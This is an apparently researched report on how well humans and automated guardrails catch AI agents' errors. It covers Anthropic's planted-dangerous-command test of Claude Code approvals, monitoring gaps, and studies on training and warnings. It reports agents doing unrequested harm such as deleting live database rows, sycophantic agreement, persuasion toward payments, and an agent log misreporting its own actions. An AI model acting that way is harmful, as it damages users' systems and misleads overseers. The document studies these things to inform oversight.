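Researchers can plant a dangerous mistake to see how people handle it, instead of waiting for thousands of cases. In 2026 Anthropic planted dangerous commands among the approval requests that Claude Code sends its users, and auto mode stopped far more of the commands than people did. Studies of videos, code and scientific work have made similar comparisons, and people did much better in some of them.

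### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study, approving or refusing its commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

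People blocked the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also counted 800 commands that only auto mode blocked and 6 that only people blocked. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
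| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A person and auto mode together would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Radpour's argument for redundancy depends on the person and the machine missing different things. Here people caught about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% overall. If the errors had been independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 instead of about 6. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

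That 5% is the figure that matters to an organisation deciding whether to put a person behind a guardrail. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a transparency standard for AI companies that would similarly measure how reliably human reviewers catch problems, after allowing for gaps and failures in automated monitoring. It estimates that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, so reviewers would never see most of what a monitor misses.

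Having a person read every command also takes a lot of time for each extra dangerous action caught. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, people who performed like the testers would have to review about 175,000 actions to stop one dangerous action that auto mode had let through. A reviewer who caught half of the dangerous actions auto mode missed would raise the combined catch rate to 94.5%, but would still have to read about 18,000 actions for each extra one caught.

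Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking only about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got past 50 requests may have differed in other ways.

### What the experiment leaves open

Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result. The gap is too wide for a small bias to explain, but the choice of commands matters a great deal, and these were clearly dangerous. When Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code deliberately vague requests, auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions. Nobody asked people to review those actions, so we don't know whether people would have done better. More generally, Gan and Gan point out that tests with planted errors measure only how well a checker detects the kinds of error somebody thought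 to plant.

Simon Willison, an independent developer, pointed out that even on these commands auto mode would have let 11% through.

The study also didn't train the testers to look for dangerous commands. They were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose and knew little about what a command might destroy. A developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully, though people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care too. The experiment is strong evidence that a guardrail beats routine approval by untrained people, but it doesn't show how trained people would have done.

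Anthropic did not compare false alarm rates, but other figures suggest that including them wouldn't change the ranking. In ordinary use, people reject only about 3% of command requests, so their false alarm rate can't be much higher than that. Auto mode's was 0.4% on real actions at launch. Combining these rates with the catch rates gives a sensitivity, d′, of about 0.8 for people and 3.9 for auto mode. These estimates are rough because the rates come from different groups of people and different versions of the software. Auto mode may also raise more false alarms now. At Gusto, which uses it, about 10% of sessions include at least one block, but it is unclear how many of those blocks were justified.

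### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use, in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It used only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how much harm the agent had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. The agent did harm that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that the company tested.

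These are real projects, but nobody assigned users to manual approval or auto mode at random. If users follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, manual sessions will include more work on live databases, where mistakes are serious, and manual approval will look worse than it is. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, because auto mode lets the agent work longer without interruption, which gives it more chances to do harm.

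The comparison also counts only flagged sessions, so without the flagging rates it can't rule out that serious harm is more common in auto mode. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. In 10,000 sessions of each kind, they would flag 100 manual sessions, about 6 of them with serious harm, and 300 auto mode sessions, about 7 of them with serious harm.

Some of the harm in manual sessions may also have come from commands that no one reviewed. By June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The 6.3% figure therefore reflects manual approval as people actually use it, which may be less safe than reading every command. The figure is still relevant to an organisation choosing between the two, because its staff may write similar rules.

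### What people are asked to review

Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March 2026. Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But according to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

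Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be changes of mind, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors, but it suggests that they read plans before answering. Plans come up less often than commands and describe the work in terms the user cares about.

This makes Anthropic's advice about high-stakes changes more reasonable than the 13.6% suggests. Reviewing two important changes a day is a different job from answering dozens of prompts an hour, and the experiment tested only the second. Users no longer do either by default, though. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that by November auto mode had become the default mode for interactive sessions on every plan, except in a configuration for American health data.

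Showing people an AI agent's work more clearly may not be enough to help them judge it accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology company to supervise an agent that browses the web. Of 31 completed attempts, 16 produced a wrong result. In one, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The cart held only two, but the participant believed the log. The researchers later designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy, and people who missed an error became more confident that the agent was right.

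### Defects that had already passed the checks

Programmers who had time to examine finished code did much better than Anthropic's testers. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%.

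That is about eight times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, where people caught 5% of auto mode's misses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because these researchers designed the defects to get past the checks. The participants also had better conditions for finding errors. They could run the code with their own inputs, they were responsible for the final version, and four of their six tasks started with faulty code. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

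In 65 of the 71 cases, people did something beyond running the required checks, but it was often the wrong thing. In one task, which involved adding up a customer's charges, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases, people ran a test that exposed the defect but misread the result. They also judged their own work poorly, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong.

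This experiment also comes closest to comparing people before and after training. After three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects before seeing these results and 51.4% afterwards. They did extra checks just as often before as after, but the share of cases in which they recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. They may have learned from the results how to check, or only that the tasks contained hidden defects. Every participant saw their results, so practice alone could also explain some of the gain.

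Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed, which fits the distinction between trained users and people who have merely used AI a lot.

### Professional reviewers

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional content reviewers with six AI models on 1,500 social media videos. The task was to identify videos that some advertisers avoid, such as those that show drugs or violence or are made for children. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's published figures.

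| Reviewer | Risky videos caught | Safe videos wrongly flagged | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 97% | 2% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 23% | $56 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 95% | 17% | $28 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 7% | $419 |

The best model caught as many risky videos as the professionals but wrongly flagged about ten times as many safe ones. The professionals' lower false alarm rate would matter even more if most videos were safe. The professionals probably did better partly because of the conditions. They watched up to a minute of each video, applied a written policy, and found something to flag in more than half the videos, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

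The comparison favours people in one respect, because the correct answers came from the reviewers themselves, with a senior colleague verifying a sample. If a reviewer and the senior colleague made the same mistake, it counted as correct. The models are old, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms. The study is still good evidence that people can be sensitive checkers when checking is their main task, though it concerns videos rather than an AI's mistakes.

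Experts were worse at finding an AI's mistakes in *EduPanel* (2026), a study of a system that rates teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 55% of the largest errors but 29% of the smallest. They also rarely made a correction after catching an error. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

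### When one side sets the answers

Many comparisons of people and automated checkers use one side's judgments as the correct answers, which can decide the result in advance. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the instruction files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. They collected 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised about changes to these files, then gave three AI reviewers the same changes and access to the whole project. The best reviewer raised 3.9% of the concerns, and all three together raised 6.9%.

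The list contained only concerns that people had raised, so people scored 100% by definition, and the AI reviewers got no credit for finding problems that people had missed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people catch 25 times as many problems as AI. The study also found that in 109 of 139 cases where people and AI had both reviewed an AI-written file, a person caught something the AI had missed. This finding is one-sided too, because the study doesn't count how often the AI caught something that people had missed.

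It does show a blind spot in the AI reviewers, though, because none of them flagged any of the 38 references to files or practices that did not exist. One praised a file for its description of the folder structure, which was wrong. Many of the concerns people raised depended on knowing the project, such as whether a rule was needed at all. AI reviewers do better on ordinary code, where single tools scored from 20% to 77% in tests that Yang and colleagues cite.

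But people can only catch errors in what they review, and in the same study, nobody substantively reviewed about 72% of changes to instruction files. An organisation that relied on its people's better judgment would also have to make sure they did the reviews.

When human judgments are the standard, an automated checker can also be marked wrong for catching an error that people missed. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), an AI judge examined records of agents' work for invented or unsupported claims. It flagged 92.2% of the records that people had marked as faulty, along with 36 that people had considered sound. People may have missed errors in some of those 36. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), adjudicators settled disagreements of this kind and mostly sided with the AI, especially when it gave detailed reasons and pointed to the evidence. Well-written reasons might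 have swayed the adjudicators, so their verdicts aren't a perfect standard either.

Any list of errors that people drew up would leave some out. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. Several were impressed that the AI reviewers had read the papers' code and found faults in it. One remarked that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out".

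A fair comparison has to combine the errors that people and automated checks find and verify each one independently. İlter's audit of citations came closer to this, and he found most of the fabricated references by hand. The audit involved only one motivated expert and very few errors, but it shows that a person can add a lot when software narrows down where to look.

### An expert at an X-ray beamline

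Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, recorded how one expert scientist and a team of AI agents corrected each other's errors during three real experiments at a synchrotron, a machine that produces intense X-rays. The scientist directed the agents, and a lead agent passed work to specialist agents that ran the instrument, analysed the data and chose where to measure next. An AI system later used the transcripts to identify each corrected error, who introduced it and who first caught it.

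| | Specialists' corrected errors first caught by the scientist | Lead agent's corrected errors first caught by the scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 3 of 24 (12%) | 12 of 53 (23%) |
| Experiment 2 | 8 of 64 (12%) | 4 of 73 (5%) |
| Experiment 3 | 15 of 57 (26%) | 11 of 64 (17%) |

These percentages count only errors that somebody caught, so they aren't catch rates. If another 57 errors by specialist agents had gone unnoticed in the third experiment, the scientist would have caught 15 of 114, or 13%. The percentages can also understate the scientist's ability, because each error is credited only to whoever caught it first. When an agent corrected itself within seconds, the scientist had no chance to catch the error. The figures therefore show how one scientist and one set of agents divided the corrections, and can't be compared with the 13.6% or the 89% from Anthropic's experiment.

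The transcripts are more useful for showing what kinds of error each side noticed. The agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 recorded errors, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. They usually found problems by reading code and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at plots and asking whether the results made physical sense. In the third experiment, the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 mm. The scientist noticed on a plot that the measurements were still 0.05 mm apart, and an agent then found and fixed the fault in the code. An automated check of the setting would have missed the fault, because the setting was correct.

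## What training AI users achieves

The scientist at the beamline spotted the faulty measurements by knowing what the results should look like. Training for AI users tries to teach a narrower skill, recognizing when an AI is wrong, in much less time. Courses take hours and usually include practice. Short lessons and warnings take minutes and make general points, such as that a chatbot can sound confident when it is mistaken. A third approach is to teach failure patterns, the kinds of question a particular AI system tends to get wrong.

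An experiment on training AI users needs an untrained group for comparison. It also needs to include both right and wrong AI advice, because training can make people reject more of each. Useful training improves people's ability to tell right advice from wrong (their sensitivity, or d′) and doesn't just make them more suspicious. Few experiments meet both conditions, and the best-known trials of courses have no untrained group.

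### Courses for doctors

Qazi and colleagues ran two randomised trials with doctors in Pakistan. In the earlier one, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 doctors took AI training that covered language models. They then had 75 minutes to work through up to six written cases. Half, chosen at random, could consult a language model as well as their usual references. Among the 58 who finished, doctors with the model scored 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without it scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, or about 83%.

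Every doctor in the trial had the training, so the gap of nearly 29 points measures how much access to the model helped trained doctors. It can't show the effect of the training itself, although the trial's abstract presents it as evidence of a "critical need for AI education".

When Goh and colleagues gave GPT-4 to doctors without a training course, their scores rose only from 74% to 76%. The doctors in Pakistan gained much more, but comparing the two trials doesn't show that training was the reason. The Pakistani doctors started from 42.6%, so they had far more to gain from simply copying a good model, and even with its help they scored no higher than Goh's doctors did. The trials also differed in their participants and setting. Any of these differences could explain the larger gain.

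The later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested whether trained doctors notice bad advice. Its 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

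| | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the planted errors lowered doctors' scores by 14 points on reasoning and 18 points on first-choice diagnosis, so wrong advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training.

The same figures look better when we count how many errors got through. If the planted errors didn't lower doctors' accuracy on the three cases without errors, doctors chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors, or about 54% using the adjusted difference. If each planted error pointed to a wrong diagnosis, the doctors kept more than half of them out of their final answers. But some doctors avoided the errors by never reading them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the doctors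 in each group consulted ChatGPT.

Zwaan and colleagues object that wrong advice from a human colleague would mislead doctors too. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI is unusually good at misleading people. It matters less for reliability, because a doctor whom any plausible adviser can mislead will still miss some of the AI's errors.

The bigger problem is again that there was no untrained group for comparison. The trained doctors lost 14 points. Untrained doctors might have lost 30, which would make the course well worth its 20 hours, or the same 14, which would mean it achieved nothing. To measure the course's effect, researchers would need to give it to half of the doctors and then show both halves a mixture of good and bad advice.

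### A workshop with an untrained group

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared classes of 13- to 15-year-olds at a French school, some of which received a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups to predict whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, try it, judge the result, and revise the prompt if necessary.

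Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others each solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and the pupils didn't know this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected an incomplete prompt | 48.5% | 33.3% |
| Rejected a complete prompt | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

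The pupils from the workshop caught more bad prompts than the others did and rejected only slightly more good ones. Their d′, a measure of how well they told good prompts from bad, was about 0.6, against about 0.4 for the others. That difference could be due to chance, but the difference in follow-up questions probably isn't. The workshop group's judgements of whether the chatbot had answered correctly also matched the quality of the prompt more closely, and their final answers scored modestly higher.

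This is the most encouraging result for training people in general habits of checking, because the pupils never practised the science problems in the workshop. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, not at random, so the classes may have differed beforehand. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. To protect the pupils' privacy, the researchers kept no transcripts, so they had to infer the quality of each answer from the prompt that produced it. The pupils also improved mainly at managing a conversation with a chatbot, which is only part of catching its errors.

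Pupils completed questionnaires about their own knowledge of generative AI and their awareness of their own thinking. Neither set of answers reliably predicted how well they used the chatbot or how they scored. An organisation that surveys its staff after an AI literacy course may therefore learn very little about whether they can catch a mistake.

### Short lessons

A few minutes of training can make people more suspicious of AI without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a brief lesson on 36 students in their final year of school in Estonia. Nineteen of them, chosen at random, spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it sensibly, with screenshots of its mistakes.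 The other 17 read only a general introduction. All of them then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong solution | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Rejected a right solution | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Students who read the lesson accepted slightly fewer wrong solutions than those who didn't, but that difference could easily be chance. They also rejected more right solutions, and that difference was statistically significant. If each rejection is treated as an alarm, d′, which measures how well students told wrong solutions from right ones, was about 0.4 for those who read the lesson and about 0.7 for those who didn't. These estimates are rough because there were so few students, but they don't suggest that the lesson improved students' judgment.

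Rejecting a wrong solution also helped students little. Across both groups, they did so 69 times and then found the right answer 22 times (32%), while guessing among the four options would have been right 25% of the time. Anyone who rejected a right solution could only get the puzzle wrong, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. Students would have got 50% of the puzzles right by accepting every solution. If both groups were equally good at solving the puzzles, students who read the lesson got about 40% right overall and the others about 47%.

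The design exaggerates the harm, since in real life a person who distrusts a right answer can still reach it by working the problem out. Earlier experiments have also found benefits. Puppart and Aru cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. That experiment didn't use a real chatbot, though, and Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust simulated AI differently.

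Encouraging users to distrust AI doesn't seem to help either. The German research programme TRR 318 describes experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that got worse as the session went on. Urging people to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

Other lessons try to change how people talk to the AI. A common problem is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, asked 60 people to rank items by usefulness in survival scenarios, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o, and submit a final version. People whose first ranking was worse received worse advice, because GPT-4o tended to repeat their wrong choices.

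Halfway through, everyone watched a short video about AI and its tendency to agree. Then 28 people learned general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other 32 learned to counter sycophancy, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence. With their new prompts, GPT-4o became much less likely to place a wrong item in the exact position the user had given it. But it still included the users' wrong items about as often as before, and neither lesson detectably improved the final rankings.

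The AI's answer was not independent of the user's, as in the trial by Everett and colleagues. An organisation can prevent this without training anyone, by having the AI answer before the user shares their own view with it.

A more elaborate lesson, LLMimic, has people play a language model going through the main stages of chatbot training. They predict the next word, imitate sample answers and then choose whichever answer a simulated reward system prefers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 141 people took this lesson and another 133 watched a video on the history of AI. An AI agent then tried to persuade each person to donate to the charity Save the Children, to hand over money for no particular cause, or to choose a hotel it was promoting.

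The lesson lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, so an agent that would otherwise have persuaded half of the people would persuade about 37%. The result only just reached statistical significance. It is also hard to count as an improvement in reliability, because giving to a children's charity isn't a mistake, and someone who refuses every request avoids scams and good causes alike. Among people who paid anything, those who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity (an average of $72, against $63) and less to the agent with no cause ($43, against $61), which hints that they distinguished between the two. But these averages leave out everyone who refused, so they aren't directly comparable. The experiment didn't test whether people could spot a wrong answer.

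### Warnings

A warning is the simplest form of training, and most chatbots already display one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested warnings with a simulated medical AI. Participants judged whether patients had an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. Most people can do this well without help. The AI gave the right advice on 50 of 60 pictures, and all ten errors were on pictures with one particular mixture, such as 60% dark cells and 40% light.

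In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, while others read that 80% were correct. In the other two, the warning was only that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often participants answered incorrectly on the ten pictures the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Warned of errors | Not warned | Worked without AI |
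|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 175 | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2: general warning | 198 | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3: general warning | 243 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warnings seemed to work in the first two experiments, but the third used the same general message as the second and found almost no benefit while the AI was giving advice. The wording of a warning may also matter less than the first experiment suggests. People who read that the AI was 80% correct made errors on 20% of these pictures, and people who read that it was 20% wrong made errors on 13%, but the difference was not reliable.

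The warnings had no obvious downside, unlike the lesson in Estonia. In the first experiment, warned and unwarned people did equally well on the pictures where the AI was right. This is probably because the task was easy. Someone who doubted the AI could see the answer in the picture, whereas a student who doubted ChatGPT's solution had to solve a hard puzzle.

The third experiment's unassisted group also shows how much wrong advice can reduce accuracy. Averaged over all 60 pictures, people with the AI were wrong about 6% of the time, with or without a warning, and people without it about 3% of the time. The AI alone was wrong 17% of the time. People corrected most of its errors, but they would have been more accurate without it.

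Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and had everyone classify more pictures. In the third experiment, people who had worked with the AI without a warning still made errors on 24% of the critical mixture, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never seen the AI's advice. The researchers conclude that the warning gave some protection against picking up the AI's bias, but the difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant, which weakens the evidence for this.

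In the third experiment, more than 80% of the participants who used the AI said they had noticed errors. On average, they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true figure of 17%, but they still followed it. A warning that named the mixture on which the AI always failed would have shown them when to ignore it.

Other research on chatbots suggests the same. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people deal with false statements from AI, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. The reviewers consider it more promising to describe where an AI tends to fail, and cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people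 find errors in three tasks. But they describe the evidence as limited, and the AI behaviour in Cabrera's study was partly simulated.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

Before people can be taught where a real AI fails, someone has to identify its failures. Users often struggle to do this themselves. In an earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues, participants looked at examples and tried to describe where an AI was weak. Only half described it accurately, and those who did performed significantly better. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) therefore automated the search and provided people with written descriptions. In their main test, people judged whether a blurred photo of a road contained a traffic light, with advice from an image-recognition system.

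1. **Record what people do.** Twenty-five people judged photos first without the AI and then with it. This showed the researchers when people were right, when the AI was right, and when people chose to use its answer.
2. **Find where their habits fail.** Software converts each photo into a list of numbers so that similar photos end up close together. It then searches for regions in which people would make fewer mistakes if they changed their habit, either by using the AI's answer or by ignoring it.
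3. **Describe each region in words.** A language model compares examples from inside and outside the region and writes a description. The software looks for photos that the description fits wrongly, and the model tries again. In one example, a description of highways at night became one of *uncongested* highways at night, after the software found a busy city street that also matched.
4. **Teach it.** The learner judges a photo from the region and finds out whether they and the AI were right. Then they read the description, the advice to use or ignore the AI, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. At the end, they repeat any lesson they got wrong.

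The second step has a simple measure of success. For a region N, the gain from a rule is

gain = Σ (loss under the old habit − loss under the rule)

added up over all the photos in N. If a wrong answer counts as a loss of 1 and a right answer as 0, the gain is the number of mistakes that the rule would remove. The software keeps a region only if the gain is large enough. It also sets limits on the region's size and can require that the same advice suits most of the photos in it, so that a person can remember one rule for each.

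Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on traffic lights and on multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. The AI for the exam questions was GPT-3.5, which is long obsolete. Each condition of the traffic-light test had about 50 participants.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
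| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, advised on each case whether to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points, and people with the AI ended up more accurate than either the AI or people alone. Few other experiments have found such apparent synergy after training. People also took about 6 seconds per photo instead of 8.

It isn't clear how much the descriptions contributed. Another group practised on example photos and learned whether they and the AI had been right, but read no descriptions. They scored 80.4%, 2.2 points lower than the group with full lessons, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Much of the improvement may have come from practice with feedback, which Berger and colleagues also associate with better results.

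The lessons did not help on exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues offer two reasons. GPT-3.5 outperformed the participants by about 20 points, so they had little to add. It also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer, and these explanations often expressed uncertainty, so participants could already tell when to be careful. Everyone in both experiments, including the groups without lessons, had also read a summary of the AI's accuracy, so the comparison measures only what the lessons added to that summary.

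### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for other reasons why the method had failed with a language model. Perhaps GPT-3.5's errors had no pattern to teach. To check, they defined two measures for any group of questions, such as all the questions on one school topic:

coverage = AI's errors in the group ÷ all of the AI's errors

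error ratio = AI's errors in the group ÷ AI's right answers in the group

A pattern with low coverage isn't worth remembering because it accounts for few errors, and one with a low error ratio is a weak warning because the AI usually gets those questions right. Coverage can also be too high, as with "complex problems", which might include most of an AI's errors but would also include a great many right answers.

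Stringham and colleagues counted a topic as worth teaching if the AI got at least one in three questions on it wrong (an error ratio of at least 0.5). Two of MMLU's health subjects met this threshold for GPT-3.5, and together they accounted for 36.7% of its errors in health. So a lack of topics worth teaching does not explain why the lessons failed.

The descriptions were a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues had an AI judge rate how well automatically written descriptions matched the known weak topics, on a scale from 1 to 5. Mozannar's software scored 2.4 for mathematics and 2.7 for health. GPT-4o, given all the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, scored 4.5 and 3.5. People in the original experiment may have been studying inaccurate descriptions.

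The researchers also questioned whether accuracy was the right thing to measure. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of a set of exam questions, taught them Mozannar's descriptions, and then asked again. Afterwards, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting where the AI would fail, and the average improvement was large. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. They saw the same questions both times and there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions again.

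The lessons made people's predictions worse on some subjects. The share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, though it rose from 13% to 87% on questions about general world facts. A rule about where an AI fails helps only if the user recognises when it applies, and people seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit well.

Stringham and colleagues did not test whether better predictions led to more right answers. In Mozannar's experiment with the same descriptions, accuracy did not rise. Predictions can improve without accuracy improving, because someone who knows that the AI is weak on a topic still has to answer the question.

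We can work out when it pays to ignore the AI. If the error ratio for a topic is r, the AI is right on 1/(1 + r) of the questions. A person who answers without it does better only if their own accuracy, h, is higher than that:

h > 1/(1 + r)

At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right 67% of the time. Mozannar's participants were right 53% of the time on their own. If they were no better than that on the AI's weak topics, a rule against using the AI there would have made them less accurate. Ignoring the AI would make them more accurate only at an error ratio above about 0.9, while for an expert who is right 95% of the time the threshold is about 0.05. Learning the AI's weak topics can therefore help a specialist and harm a beginner, though a beginner could still use that knowledge to decide when to ask a specialist or look something up.

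People who distrust the AI only on topics they have learned can catch no more than the share of its errors that fall within those topics. On MathCAMPS, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o had one topic worth teaching, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Someone who caught every error in that topic would still miss nearly 89% of GPT-4o's errors, unless they caught some in another way.

### When the model changes

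The same mathematics problems show how quickly such lessons go out of date. GPT-3.5 had five topics where it failed often enough to be worth teaching, which covered 37.6% of its errors, and GPT-4o had one. Staff who learned all five and then switched to GPT-4o would have kept distrusting the model on at least four topics where it no longer failed that often. Changing supplier causes the same problem. Of three Claude 3 models released at the same time, one had four topics worth teaching and the other two had seven each.

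Researchers therefore have to find and describe the weak points of each new model, then teach users about them. Mozannar's method also requires new data on how people use the model, because its rules correct people's habits as well as the AI's errors.

As models improve, there is also less to teach users about where they fail. An AI that is right 99% of the time may have no recognisable topic on which it fails one time in three. Stringham and colleagues suggest accepting lower error ratios for highly accurate models, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. But at an error ratio of 0.05, the AI gets 20 questions right for each one it gets wrong. A sufficiently skilled user who checks all 21 answers will find the error, but a user who just distrusts the AI on that topic will reject 20 right answers to avoid one wrong one.

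General habits of checking should stay useful longer than a list of one model's weaknesses. The French pupils learned to ask whether an answer did what they wanted, which applies to any chatbot. Clerc and colleagues tested them only two days after the workshop, so it is unknown whether they kept asking.

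## Why people accept wrong AI answers

People who know how to check an AI's answers may still skip the check, or look at a wrong answer and believe it. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour course were still misled by planted errors, and most of Vicente and Matute's participants kept following an AI after noticing its mistakes. People accept wrong answers for several reasons, some easier to change than others.

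### How checking lapses

When errors are rare, checking feels like a waste of time. If a check takes t minutes and catches a share d of the errors made by an AI with accuracy a, then

checking time per error caught = t / (d × (1 − a))

Users learn to stop checking AI answers because nearly every check finds nothing. Suppose a check takes one minute and catches half of all errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the user catches an average of one error for every 20 minutes of checking. At 99% accuracy, catching one error takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, and at 99.9% it takes about 33 hours. The user also spends their own time on checking, while a missed error may harm someone else, such as a patient.

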